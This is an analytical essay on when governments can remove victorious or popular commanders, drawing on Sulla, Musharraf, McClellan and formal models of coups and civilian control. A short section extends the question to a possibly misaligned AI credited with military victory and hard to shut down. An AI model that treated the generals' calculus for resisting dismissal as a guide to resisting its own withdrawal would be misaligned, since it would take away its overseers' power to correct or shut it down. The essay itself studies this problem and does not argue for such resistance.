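# Removing successful or popular commanders during and after wars, and what it implies for an AI credited with victory

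## What removing a commander means and why it can fail

Governments at war change their commanders fairly often, and few people object when the commander is losing. The harder question is when a government can successfully remove a commander whom the country believes is winning the war or has already won it. The government may want to remove him because he disobeys, wants a wider war than the cabinet does, or is starting to look like a rival.

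Abraham Lincoln removed George McClellan, whose soldiers adored him, in 1862, and Harry Truman removed Douglas MacArthur in 1951. Both generals gave up their commands. When politicians in Rome gave Sulla's command to another man in 88 BC, Sulla marched his army on the city. The outcome depended largely on the officers and soldiers around each commander, who had to decide how to respond to the order.

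### Terms

Removal means any act that ends a commander's control of forces, including dismissal, transfer, forced retirement, or a war leader's election defeat, such as Winston Churchill's in 1945. Sidelining means moving a commander to a post with rank but little power, without formal disgrace, as Stalin did in 1946 when he sent Marshal Zhukov to run the Odessa military district. Victory credit is the belief, true or not, that a particular commander or system won the battle or the war. Britons who said that Wellington beat Napoleon at Waterloo gave him victory credit, regardless of how much the Prussians contributed.

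Civilian control is the rule that elected or appointed political leaders, not officers, decide on the use of force and on who commands. Joe Biden exercised it in 2021 when he overruled senior officers and pulled American troops out of Afghanistan, as Rosa Brooks (2025) recounts in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*. Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn put the rule in a strong form in an article that the National Defense University assigns to senior American officers. They argue that officers are agents, and that civilians have authority over them because voters chose the civilians, whether or not the civilians are wiser. In their view, civilians therefore have "a right to be wrong". A government may be entitled to remove a winning general even when doing so is a mistake, so whether a removal was wise is a separate question from whether it worked.

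People disagree about where this authority stops. Samuel Huntington argued in 1957 that politicians should defer to officers on how to use force, and officers to politicians on political and strategic questions. A winning general can use that division to argue that the government is interfering in decisions that belong to officers. Feaver and Kohn answer that civilian leaders decide where the line is at any given time. Risa Brooks, in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, thinks that civilian control is mostly routine oversight and that open disobedience is rare in democratic militaries. If she is right, a democratic leader who hesitates to dismiss a hero is probably more afraid of voters and legislators than of a mutiny.

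A coup is an illegal attempt by the military or other members of the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive, such as the Pakistani army's overthrow of Nawaz Sharif in 1999. Powell and Thyne, two political scientists who maintain a worldwide list of coups, add that the attempt must be overt, and they count it as a success if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. The removal of a commander can fail without a coup. If a general ignores his dismissal and stays with his army but leaves the government in office, he hasn't tried to unseat anyone, so a list of coups would probably not include him.

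The guardianship dilemma is the problem that a force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) opens with Machiavelli's version, in which an able hired captain will pursue his own greatness, perhaps at his employer's expense, and a poor one will ruin his employer by losing. A government can build an army and accept the risk, or go without one, as Costa Rica chose to, and stay exposed to other threats. The paper disputes the usual logic, arguing that a grave outside threat can keep officers loyal because anyone who seized power would then have to fight the enemy too. On that argument, victory removes one of the army's reasons to stay loyal.

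### From the order to the handover

A minister's order dismissing a commander has no effect on the army until other people act on it. The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that all government depends on opinion in this way, because force is always on the side of the governed. He applied this to even the most military despotisms. An emperor might force his subjects to act against their will, but he still had to persuade his own guards.

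Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who published an influential theory of organisations in 1938, took a similar view of individual orders. Walsh and Brady's *Chester Barnard revisited* quotes his claim that the person who receives an order decides whether it has authority. Most orders fall in his "zone of indifference", where subordinates comply without asking. But he warned that when an order seems to contradict the organisation's main purpose, people are likely to carry it out badly or not at all, unless someone explains why there is no real contradiction. Ordering an army at war to give up a winning general is a clear example. Barnard mostly had companies in mind, though, and he noted that a soldier, unlike an employee, cannot reject authority by quitting.

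Between the decision and the handover, four things have to happen:

1. Someone with a claim to the power of dismissal issues the order.
2. The order reaches the commander and the people under him.
3. Those people choose whether to go along with it.
4. The successor takes over, and the forces answer to him.

Sulla's removal failed because his soldiers refused to accept it. The tribune Sulpicius had transferred command of the coming war against King Mithridates from Sulla to Marius, and he sent officers to the camp at Nola to collect the army. Sulla got there before them. According to Plutarch's *Sulla*, in the 1916 translation, the soldiers stoned the officers to death when they learned what had happened. Appian explains in *Civil Wars* that the soldiers expected a great deal of plunder from this war and feared that Marius would enlist other men for it. Only one of Sulla's senior officers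 stayed with him, and the rest fled back to Rome, according to History of War's *Sulla's attack on Rome or battle of the Esquiline Forum, 88 BC*.

At about five in the afternoon on 12 October 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, sacked the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was on his way home from Sri Lanka, and named General Ziauddin Butt in his place. The chief of the general staff, the corps commanders at Rawalpindi and Karachi and several other officers refused to accept Butt and staged a coup, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2009). State television had broadcast the dismissal. *Pakistan army takes over state television and radio* (1999), a bulletin from the Committee to Protect Journalists, reports that troops had taken over the broadcaster's headquarters by about seven o'clock and that the next political news it carried was that Sharif's government had fallen.

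Sharif had managed the same thing a year earlier. In 1998 he forced out Musharraf's predecessor, Jehangir Karamat, and Karamat went. Sharif held the same office both times, so his formal position cannot explain the difference. A retired general who had served at army headquarters told Dawn that the army was unhappy about how Karamat had gone, and that he believed the commanders had been working on a coup for a long time. Possibly the first removal used up some of the obedience that the second one needed. (Musharraf was no national hero in 1999, so the case is more informative about how dismissals fail than about the effects of fame.)

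Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000, treats them as coordination games, in which each officer wants to do what the others do and so acts on his beliefs about them. *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Good Authority's review of Singh's book, explains that plotters seize the main broadcaster to convince everyone in uniform that the coup already has the army's support. The same reasoning should apply to a dismissal. Each colonel will salute the new commander if he expects the other colonels to, but if he expects them to hold out, obeying the government becomes the risky choice.

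*#Reviewing Seizing Power*, in The Strategy Bridge, questions whether expectations explain as much as Singh thinks. In Ghana in 1967, the plotters controlled the messaging, but the coup still collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. The objection seems fair, at least for that case. Some soldiers obey because they guess that others will, and some because they are attached to a person or a government. A popular commander may have an advantage with both groups.

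Removing a commander depends on people who could refuse to carry out the order, though this is easy to forget when nobody resists. Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the American presidency, argued in 1960 that MacArthur's recall only appeared to carry itself out. According to SuperSummary's *Presidential Power and the Modern Presidents*, a study guide to his book, Neustadt thought it appeared that way because a determined president gave an unambiguous order, and the people who carried it out accepted his authority and acted promptly. The American dismissals of 2025 look similar. In the first two months of his second term, Donald Trump fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, along with several other service leaders, and Rosa Brooks concludes that civilians were "most assuredly controlling the military". But the public did not credit any of these officers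 with just having won a war, so the dismissals were a fairly easy test of civilian control.

The handover can also fail without a mutiny. Jack Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can be disloyal to a dictator either by staging a coup or by standing aside while an uprising succeeds. Similarly, after a dismissal, subordinates might accept the new commander's title but do very little for him. Or they might serve him faithfully, but he might not be good enough. Either way, the war goes worse and people start asking for the old commander back.

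### Five conditions

Five conditions might explain why some removals hold and others do not, though some may turn out not to matter much. A condition is not necessary if a removal succeeds without it, and not enough by itself if a removal fails with it in place.

- Legal authority is a recognised right to dismiss the commander, held by an identifiable office. Evidence for its importance would be officers who obey a dismissal they dislike and give the law as their reason, or officers who exploit a dispute about who may dismiss whom. Evidence against would be removals that hold with no legal basis. Sharif's failure in 1999 already suggests that the formal powers of a prime minister are not sufficient.
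- Obedience of the force is the willingness of subordinates to follow the successor and not the person removed. There is a danger of circularity, because if the only sign of willingness is that they did obey, the condition explains nothing. The useful evidence dates from before the outcome: letters, private soundings, the reaction to an earlier dismissal. A removal that held although much of the army had seemed ready to refuse would count against it.
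- A ready successor is someone able to take over the command at once without a serious loss of performance. Leaders who put off a removal until they have a replacement, or who bring the old commander back after a defeat, are evidence that this matters. A removal that holds under a mediocre replacement is evidence that it does not.
- Political cost is the support, votes or allies a leader loses by removing a popular commander. It could matter by deterring leaders from acting, or by forcing them to reverse a removal they have already made. A leader who waits until after an election is evidence of deterrence. If the public is furious and the commander stays removed anyway, that counts against the idea that anger can undo the decision.
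- A safe exit is an outcome for the removed commander that is better than resisting, such as honours, a pension or freedom from prosecution. The condition predicts that commanders go quietly when they have a comfortable retirement ahead and fight when they expect prison. A commander who accepts disgrace without resisting, or who rejects a generous offer, counts against it.

Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. A parade and a medal give the commander a good exit but also add to his fame. Lining up a successor takes time, and other officers notice. According to Dawn, Musharraf left for Sri Lanka with a contingency plan ready in case Sharif tried to remove him.

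### Why the question now extends to AI

An AI model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of data, instead of writing its rules by hand, to produce text, predictions or recommendations. Militaries already use such models for planning and analysis in wartime. In Operation Epic Fury, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through a platform called the Maven Smart System (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). A system that people credit with success might be hard to withdraw for some of the same reasons that a popular general is hard to dismiss.

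Dependence on these tools is growing. A Pentagon official said more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems, which affects whether a successor is ready (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Pentagon can still change the models it relies on, though. In September 2026, it was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, with a target of October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

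The most worrying case is a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its operators did not intend and would not endorse. If such a system had helped win a war, its operators might have excellent reasons to shut it down but very little public support for doing so.

No country is known to have faced the question of removing an AI credited with victory, so the evidence is indirect. Formal models can show which assumptions lead to loyalty and which to a coup, but not how often those assumptions hold. Case histories can trace who did what between the order and the handover, but only for a small number of famous people who may not be typical. Statistical studies cover far more coups, purges and dismissals, but rulers may avoid dismissing the officers they fear most, which complicates the results. Polls and survey experiments measure how the public reacts to a dismissal, so they are mainly useful for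 judging how much support a leader might lose. Only the record of withdrawn AI systems concerns machines directly, but the people who lost those systems did not credit them with a victory.

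## What models of rulers and generals predict

Most models of civil-military relations are about coups or everyday arguments over policy. Each model below isolates a reason why a general might accept dismissal or refuse it, though none was designed to explain how a government dismisses a war hero.

### Duty or fear of punishment

Samuel Huntington thought that officers obey because their profession teaches them to. In his account, an officer corps resembles the medical profession, with its own expertise, entry standards and sense of responsibility to society. He called the bargain in which politicians and officers each keep to their own sphere "objective control". He wrote that an officer must carry out a state decision even if it "runs violently counter to his military judgment" (quoted in Blankshain 2020, *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*).

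If Huntington is right, a victorious commander who is dismissed will hand over his command, perhaps after a private protest, and his subordinates will obey his successor. The commander's fame should make little difference. But Huntington's theory does little to predict what officers will do if they believe that the government dismissed a general over how he fought, and so broke its side of the bargain.

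Peter Feaver was dissatisfied with this account and later proposed an alternative based on the economics of employers and employees. Civilians are the employers. Officers either "work", doing what civilians asked in the way they asked, or "shirk", which includes energetically pursuing a goal civilians did not choose. Officers decide by estimating whether civilians will notice shirking and whether they will punish it. According to *Agency Theory*, an article on whether this approach suits African democracies, economists usually assume punishment follows automatically once the employer detects shirking. Feaver drops that assumption because civilians may be too weak to punish an army.

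When a government dismisses a popular commander, its ability to punish him for staying seems to matter more than its ability to monitor him, since anyone can see whether he has left his headquarters. Credit for victory probably makes punishment harder, because legislators, jurors and soldiers may take his side. Feaver's theory therefore suggests that a hero will resist more readily than an obscure general with the same grievance. He will probably start with methods that are hard to punish, such as leaking information or lobbying friends in the legislature. Richard Kohn, whom Blankshain also quotes, lists both among the ways American officers get around civilian authority without doing anything clearly illegal.

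The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* reports Feaver's finding that, on many of Huntington's own indicators, American civilians did not adopt objective control during the Cold War. That undermines Huntington's explanation of how the United States prevailed, but officers could still be acting out of professional duty. Feaver allows for this by counting honour among the things officers want, along with particular policies and as much autonomy as possible. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of the military services to his theory.

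The two explanations probably work best together. Lindsay Cohn, another scholar in Blankshain's survey, borrows from the sociologist Max Weber the idea that self-interest is the weakest motive for obedience, and that control is most stable when people also share ideals and think the authority legitimate. Feaver himself doubted that his theory would be much use in countries where coups are a real danger and officers have no tradition of submitting to civilians. (*Agency Theory* disagrees, partly on the grounds that regional organisations can help civilians to secure obedience.)

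### Why victory protects a general, and for how long

So far the government's reasons for dismissing anyone have not come into it. Kedziora and Stone (2009), in *Rulers and Generals*, a working paper, model a ruler who wants to win a war but cannot tell whether his general is any good. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance determines whether conditions at the front favour attack or defence, with equal probability.
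2. The general forms a private judgement about the conditions. A competent general is always right, and an incompetent one might as well toss a coin. Neither he nor the ruler knows which type he is.
3. He attacks or defends. Defending leaves the front where it is. Attacking can move it either way, and is worth the risk on average only if conditions favour it.
4. If neither side has won outright, the ruler keeps the general or appoints a replacement.
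5. Whoever is now in command makes a new judgement and chooses again, and then the game ends.

The ruler cares only about the final military position, so in step 4 he keeps the general if he thinks the general is at least as likely to be competent as the replacement, and fires him otherwise.

Victory helps the general because it raises the ruler's estimate of his competence. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time in good conditions and 20% in bad ones. (These numbers are invented, but the method of updating is the paper's.) If generals follow their own judgement, a competent one attacks only in good conditions and wins 80% of the time. An incompetent one attacks at random and wins 50%. Each victory therefore multiplies the odds that the general is competent by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each defeat multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

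A general who starts at 50% rises to 62% after one victory and about 80% after three. If he then loses a battle, he falls back to 62%, still above an untested replacement at 50%. A general who loses his first battle drops to 29%, and the ruler fires him.

This protection is relative, so a general with an excellent record can still lose his job to an even better candidate. It also lasts only while there is fighting left to do. If the general wins the war outright in the first round, the game ends before the ruler has to decide whom to keep. The model can explain why a leader hesitates to dismiss a winning general during a war, but skill in battle is no longer much of a reason to keep him once the war is over.

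Kedziora and Stone's main interest is in how the fear of dismissal changes the way generals fight. Their general cares somewhat about winning, gains from keeping his command and suffers a penalty if the ruler removes him. When the penalty is light, he can afford to follow his own judgement. When it is severe, his behaviour depends on his reputation:

- If the ruler thinks he is better than the replacement, he can keep his job by doing nothing, because the ruler learns nothing new about him. He therefore stays on the defensive even when he sees a good opportunity.
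- If the ruler thinks he is worse than the replacement, doing nothing means certain dismissal. Attacking gives him at least some chance of survival, so he attacks even when he expects to lose.

Generals gamble when a harsh ruler blames them for past defeats. The gambles tend to fail, which further lowers the ruler's opinion of his remaining commanders. Kedziora and Stone think this is why autocracies often fight worse once a war turns against them.

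They illustrate the argument with Churchill and Hitler. Archibald Wavell, the British commander in the Middle East, took more than 100,000 Italian prisoners in the winter of 1940–41, but Churchill replaced him after an offensive failed in June 1941. His successor, Claude Auchinleck, resisted pressure to attack early and lost the command in August 1942. Both preferred dismissal to ordering attacks they thought unwise. Hitler's generals risked more than dismissal. He stripped Erich Hoepner of his rank, pension and decorations, and imprisoned Count von Sponeck, whom the regime executed in 1944.

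The examples fit the claim about punishment better than the claim about ability. Wavell's credit lasted about five months, less than the invented numbers above would suggest. Hitler often fired generals for disobeying him, but the model doesn't include disobedience. But Erwin Rommel retreated from Egypt against Hitler's explicit orders and kept his career, which Kedziora and Stone tentatively attribute to his earlier record. They chose these cases themselves and left systematic testing for later.

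This model's biggest gap on the question of removal is that a general cannot refuse to leave when the ruler fires him.

### When the army can turn on the ruler

In the guardianship dilemma, the general does have a choice. McMahon and Slantchev argue that an outside enemy can keep him loyal, and a numerical example shows how. The ruler's guard has a strength of 1 and the general's army a strength of 4, so a coup succeeds with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Attempting one lowers the general's payoff by 0.3. Ruling the country is worth 1 to him, life under the present ruler 0.25, and defeat 0. A foreign enemy also has a strength of 4, and the army has a 50% chance of beating it, whoever is in charge.

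- During the war, loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A coup is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10, so the general stays loyal.
- After the enemy is gone, loyalty is worth 0.25 and a coup is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.50, so he rebels.

The general's character is the same in both lines. He stays loyal whenever the strength of the threat is at least (S/c) × [S/(S + 1) − (b + c)], where S is the strength of his army, c is the cost of a coup and b is the value of life under the ruler. With these numbers, the threshold is about 3.3.

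The ruler can protect himself by keeping the army small. To be safe after the war, he would have to cut it from 4 to about 1.2. McMahon and Slantchev show that a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always set the general's resources at a level that gives him no reason to rebel, although this may leave the country poorly defended. In their model, coups happen only when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who fears a strong enemy pays for a large army, and a general who can see that the enemy is actually weak uses that army against the ruler.

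The implications for the end of a war are unclear. McMahon and Slantchev expect rulers' and generals' estimates to converge during long wars and diverge during long periods of peace, which would make the first months after a victory relatively safe. But their game ends once the army has faced the enemy, so it does not model those months. They also acknowledge that if a threat suddenly disappeared, the government could be in grave danger, and they suggest that some rulers might prefer to keep a rivalry going.

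They also dispute the common view that rulers get rid of able generals once the danger has passed. In their model, a ruler always wants the most competent general available and controls him by limiting his resources. As evidence, they traced the 27 members of Iraq's high command, excluding Saddam Hussein, from the last two years of the Iran–Iraq War. Eleven kept the same position, eight were promoted, two died, two retired and four disappeared from the record. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 76% of those still alive.

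McMahon and Slantchev call this evidence suggestive, which seems about right. They followed the officers only until 1990 or 1991, by which time Iraq had invaded Kuwait and needed its generals again. An average for a whole high command is also weak evidence of what happens to the one or two men the public sees as heroes.

Paine agrees that outside threats can produce loyalty, but only certain kinds do. In his model of dictators facing popular uprisings and rebellions, a competent, professional army can often expect to survive a change of regime, so it has little reason to save the dictator. It will fight hard only against radical movements that threaten the whole elite. A famous general may be in an especially strong position, because any new government would want his support. If so, a ruler who dismisses him has to worry about whether the army will revolt immediately and whether it will defend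 the government in the next crisis.

Rebel leaders who win power by force often share it with their top commanders rather than remove them. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine argue that these deals are unusually credible because the parties have fought alongside each other for years. They think this helps explain why such regimes last so long. Leaving a victorious commander in place may sometimes be the more stable choice, at least for a ruler who trusts him.

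### Promises that a government has no reason to keep

Shrinking the army after a war protects the ruler only if the army does not act against the ruler first. After the English Civil War, the New Model Army acted before Parliament could disband it. A government might try to prevent this by promising the soldiers good pay for years to come, but the promise works only if the soldiers believe it.

Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, show why soldiers might not trust a government's promise of future pay. In their basic model, a new democracy inherits an army built to repress its citizens. The government has no use for this army and will disband it as soon as it can, but must keep it for one period. Because the soldiers know this, promises of later wages are worthless to them. To prevent a coup, the government has to make a single payment now that exceeds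 what they would expect to gain from taking power.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a soldier would earn 3 a year under military rule and 1 as a civilian in a democracy, and values next year's income at 90% of this year's. The payment needed to keep him loyal is (0.9/0.1) × the chance that a coup succeeds × (3 − 1), or 18 times that chance. If a coup has a 10% chance of success, the government must pay 1.8, which it can afford. If the chance is 30%, it must pay 5.4, but the most it could pay each soldier is 3, because the military regime would itself have to tax as heavily as possible to pay that much. The soldiers therefore attempt a coup, even though a believable promise of future wages would have left both sides better off.

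Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to war by adding a foreign threat that has some chance of disappearing each period. The government keeps its army until the threat disappears. The longer the soldiers expect the threat to last, the more they trust the government's promise of future wages, and the easier it is for the government to prevent a coup. If they expect the threat to end soon, they also expect to lose their jobs soon. McMahon and Slantchev reach much the same conclusion, but in their model the enemy discourages coups by making power less attractive to seize, rather than by making the government's promises credible.

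McMahon and Slantchev object that no government can disband an army overnight, so the continuing danger of a coup should give it a reason to keep paying. The objection is reasonable when the promise is to a whole army. It is weaker when the promise is to one general, because a government can honour him and then prosecute him a few months later, after his old units have a new commander and he has lost most of his power to retaliate.

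### When a general accepts dismissal

The choice facing a single commander fits into one inequality. He accepts dismissal if

value of retirement ≥ p × (value of power) + (1 − p) × (value of punishment),

where p is the chance that resistance succeeds. Let power be worth 100 and punishment −100. If a comfortable retirement is worth 20, he goes quietly as long as 20 ≥ 100p − 100(1 − p), which means that p is no higher than 0.6. If retirement means prosecution, worth −60, the limit falls to 0.2. A general with a 40% chance of success would accept the first offer and fight the second. Julius Caesar, who expected his enemies to prosecute him once he gave up his command, is the standard example of the second.

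The Acemoglu problem affects how much the general values retirement. If he thinks there is an even chance that the government will break its promise and prosecute him, a retirement nominally worth 20 is worth −20 to him, and the limit is 0.4. A government that makes generous promises but has a record of jailing former commanders may get very little from those promises.

Similarly, threatening a harsher punishment for failed resistance raises the limit only if the government treats commanders who obey better than those who resist. If it punishes both equally, retirement is also worth −100 and the limit is zero, so the general should resist however poor his chances. Kedziora and Stone's harsh rulers, who already get timid or reckless generals, would also have this problem if those generals had armies willing to follow them.

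The table shows which of the five conditions each model supports. "Yes" means that changing the condition changes the outcome in the model, and "partly" means that the condition has a limited or indirect role.

| Model | Legal authority | Obedience of the force | Ready successor | Political cost | Safe exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huntington | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Feaver | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
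| Kedziora and Stone | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| McMahon and Slantchev | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Paine | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Acceptance inequality | No | Yes, through p | No | No | Yes |

Political cost gets the least support, perhaps only because the modellers were interested in other things. Feaver allows for it indirectly, since weak politicians in his model find it harder to punish officers. In the other models, no ruler loses votes by firing a hero. Legal authority also gets little support, because most of the models assume that the ruler may dismiss anyone.

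### What the models leave out

Most of the formal models omit norms, which are easy to add. Suppose a general would feel disgraced by resisting, at a loss of 60 points whether he won or lost. With a retirement worth 20, he would now accept removal up to p = 0.9 instead of 0.6. A fairly strong sense of duty could therefore matter more than anything the government offers him. But nobody can measure the 60 in advance, and analysts may be tempted to infer it afterwards from the fact that he obeyed.

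The inequality also assumes that the general knows p. In practice, p depends on what officers guess about one another, as in Singh's account of coups. McMahon and Slantchev say that theirs is not a general model of coups and does not cover how plotters organise one. They treat the general and his army as a single player, so the army cannot desert him. A real commander may overestimate his following and resist when he should have retired, or underestimate it and give up a fight that he would have won. The government can misjudge his following too, and may put off a dismissal that the army would have accepted.

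The rulers in these models also have no vanity. Kedziora and Stone's ruler cares only about the military position, and McMahon and Slantchev's only about staying in power at a reasonable cost. Neither would fire a good general out of jealousy, or keep a bad one to avoid admitting a mistake. Hitler replaced his chief of staff, Franz Halder, who had argued against the 1942 offensive in the Caucasus. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, remembered Hitler as triumphant at the time because he had once again proved that "he was right and the generals wrong", but by February 1943 the Sixth Army had surrendered at Stalingrad.

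## Lincoln and McClellan, 1862

Abraham Lincoln took about fifteen months to remove George McClellan. He first demoted him, then moved most of his troops to another general, returned them in an emergency, and finally dismissed him for good. The two men and the law were the same throughout, so the case suggests which other circumstances made the removal possible.

### McClellan's fame and his victories

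McClellan became famous in the summer of 1861, when Union troops under his overall command defeated a smaller Confederate force at Rich Mountain in western Virginia. Encyclopedia Virginia's *George B. McClellan (1826–1885)* credits the victory to William Rosecrans, one of his subordinates. After the main Union army lost the First Battle of Bull Run on 21 July, McClellan, then 34, went to Washington to rebuild it, and crowds turned out to cheer his train. *Abraham Lincoln and George B. McClellan*, from Abraham Lincoln's Classroom, quotes a letter in which he told his wife that with one more small success he might "become Dictator", though he added that he would refuse.

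Over the next few months McClellan turned the defeated troops and thousands of new volunteers into the Army of the Potomac, the main Union army in the East. He drilled and equipped them, held large parades and made sure they saw him often. In one proclamation he promised to watch over them "as a parent over his children". On 1 November 1861 Lincoln also made him general-in-chief of all the Union armies.

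McClellan's record in battle was weaker than his reputation. His campaign to take Richmond, the Confederate capital, failed in the summer of 1862. At Antietam in Maryland, on 17 September, he stopped Robert E. Lee's invasion of the North but let Lee's army get away, and historians still argue about how much credit he deserves. Encyclopedia Virginia points out that in two weeks McClellan marched his army seventy miles, fought two offensive battles and drove Lee out of Maryland, as Lincoln had asked. American Heritage's *Lincoln Fires McClellan—But Isn’t Rid of Him* (2007) stresses that he held back more than half his strength.

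McClellan therefore had one small victory, which he owed largely to someone else, and one important but incomplete one. His soldiers seem to have loved him mostly for how he treated them, including his reluctance to waste their lives. His case is a hard test of whether a government can remove a popular general, but a much easier test of whether it can remove a victorious one.

### From demotion to removal

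Lincoln removed McClellan as general-in-chief on 11 March 1862 but left him in command of the Army of the Potomac. *The Dismissal of General McClellan* (Drake, 1994), a US Air Force colonel's study of why Lincoln delayed the dismissal, reports that the president thought he was doing McClellan a kindness by giving him a chance to make up for his errors.

In late July, Lincoln offered the army to Ambrose Burnside, a friend of McClellan's who had won some successes in North Carolina. Burnside refused and told Lincoln that McClellan was the best general available. Lincoln then withdrew the army from the Richmond area and transferred most of it to General John Pope. Drake interprets this as an attempt to dismantle McClellan's command quietly, without upsetting his troops. The arrangement stopped working at the end of August, when Lee beat Pope at the Second Battle of Bull Run and the Union army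 fell back on Washington in disorder.

On 2 September Lincoln went to McClellan's house and asked him to take charge of the capital's defences. Nearly the whole cabinet objected. Three days later Lincoln told his secretary, John Hay, that McClellan had "acted badly" but that "we must use what tools we have", because nobody else in the army could man the fortifications. In the same conversation he predicted that public feeling against McClellan would make it expedient to take important commands away from him.

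Lee crossed into Maryland that week, Burnside refused the command a second time, and McClellan led the army out to fight. Nobody was eager to take responsibility for the decision. Drake notes that officials rewrote the order of 2 September to remove any mention of the president. Lincoln and Henry Halleck, the new general-in-chief, each said the other had sent McClellan into the field.

By November Lee was back in Virginia, and a few confused weeks under a new commander would no longer put Washington at risk. Lincoln had also lost patience. On 6 October he had ordered McClellan to cross the Potomac and attack, but the army did not start crossing until the 26th. When McClellan passed on a complaint about tired horses, Lincoln asked what they had done since Antietam "that fatigues anything", as the historian George Rable recounts in The Civil War Monitor's *Little Mac's Big Fall*. According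 to a HistoryNet article on the dismissal, Lincoln later explained that he had privately decided to remove McClellan if he let Lee's army get away instead of intercepting it on its way to Richmond.

The choice of successors had hardly improved. Lincoln offered Burnside the command again, and Burnside still did not feel equal to the job. This time, however, Lincoln's envoy told him that if he refused, the command would go to Joseph Hooker, whom he disliked, so Burnside accepted. He had refused in July and September partly because he could expect his friend McClellan to stay in command, which was no longer possible in November.

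### The order and the elections

Popular accounts disagree about the dates. Ohio Civil War Central's *November 5, 1862* reproduces the War Department's order, which is dated 5 November. States voted in the midterm elections on different days, the last large group on 4 November. HistoryNet's article puts the elections on 6 November and the order on 7 November.

| Date in 1862 | Elections | Commanders |
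|---|---|---|
| 13 October | | Lincoln tells his vice president that he would dismiss McClellan if it were not for the elections |
| 14 October | Indiana, Iowa, Ohio and Pennsylvania vote | |
| 24 October | | Don Carlos Buell, another cautious general, loses his command in the West |
| 4 November | New York, New Jersey, Illinois and several other states vote | |
| 5 November | | Lincoln orders McClellan's removal |
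| 7 November | | McClellan receives the order, late at night |

The next regular House election was in New Hampshire in March 1863, so Lincoln acted on the first day of a gap of about four months between elections. His remark of 13 October, which Drake takes from a biography of McClellan, is fairly direct evidence that he waited on purpose. If other leaders also choose safe moments, the removals on record will make removal look easier than it generally is. Lincoln left the exact day to Halleck, whom he authorised to issue the order at once or whenever he thought proper, according to the text reprinted in Rebellion Record (2012). Lincoln also decided at about this time that McClellan had failed a test Lincoln had privately set for him, so we can't tell from the date alone how much the elections mattered.

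Delaying McClellan's dismissal may not have helped Lincoln's party. Democrats gained about 30 seats in the House, won the governorships of New York and New Jersey, and took control of three state legislatures. The Library of America (2012) notes, however, that Republicans could still run the House with allies from the border states. Edwin Stanton, the secretary of war, had argued before the vote that dismissing McClellan would not hurt the party. Afterwards, several defeated Republican congressmen told Lincoln that keeping him had hurt them.

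Defeated candidates have a reason to blame someone else, and voters were also angry about the draft, arbitrary arrests and emancipation. In *Saving the Republic, Sinking the Republicans*, Edwards (2025) discusses what may have lowered Republican turnout in 1862. Low turnout would fit the complaint that Lincoln's supporters had lost heart, but many Republicans at the time thought their voters were away in the army.

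### Slowness or politics

Lincoln's stated reason for removing McClellan was military. On the evening of 6 November, after Lincoln had signed the removal order but before it was delivered, the veteran politician Francis Preston Blair came to the White House to plead for McClellan. Lincoln replied that McClellan had the "slows", and compared him to a drilling tool "too dull to take hold". McClellan had done very little for five weeks after Antietam, and Lincoln treated this as evidence against him, whereas in Kedziora and Stone's model inactivity can protect a well-regarded general.

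McClellan's defenders thought that radical Republicans had forced him out because he was a Democrat who opposed turning a war for the Union into a war against slavery. Lincoln had announced the Emancipation Proclamation five days after Antietam. On 7 October McClellan issued an order on the subject, reminding his troops that the remedy for political errors lay at the polls. This was a perfectly proper statement of civilian control, but not a friendly one four weeks before an election. Lincoln's order of 5 November also took a corps away from Fitz John Porter, McClellan's most ardent admirer among the generals, which suggests that he was worried about more than one man's speed. (Pope had also blamed Porter for the defeat at Bull Run.)

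Party membership alone is a poor explanation for McClellan's removal, since Lincoln had given high commands to many Democrats. Salmon Chase, his Treasury secretary, complained that Lincoln had handed the war almost entirely to his political opponents.

The two explanations also overlapped for Lincoln, who came to see each new delay by McClellan as both a military failure and a possible sign of disloyalty. On 25 September he told Hay he had heard of an officer who said the army did not mean to win a decisive victory. If it was true, Lincoln said, "his head should go off". Two days later he dismissed Major John Key, who had said the aim was to exhaust both armies and then make a compromise that would save slavery. Lincoln later admitted he had begun to fear that McClellan too was "playing false" and did not want to hurt the enemy.

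### The handover

Brigadier General Catharinus Buckingham of the War Department took the order by train to Salem, Virginia, and rode 15 miles through snow to Burnside's headquarters. He saw Burnside first, and the two went on to McClellan's camp only after Burnside had accepted the command. They arrived at about 11:30 p.m. on 7 November. McClellan read the order and said, "Well, Burnside, I turn command over to you." He told his wife that he had not let a muscle of his face move, and that the government had made "a great mistake".

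In the cases of Sulla and Musharraf, the army had time to choose a side before the successor took control. McClellan, by contrast, learned of his dismissal with his successor, Burnside, standing in front of him, and the troops heard of it only after he had agreed to go. In his covering letter, Halleck told him to hand over command immediately and go to Trenton, New Jersey, well away from the army. But Burnside asked him to stay for a few days to explain current operations, so the most popular man in the army remained with it for more than three days after losing his command.

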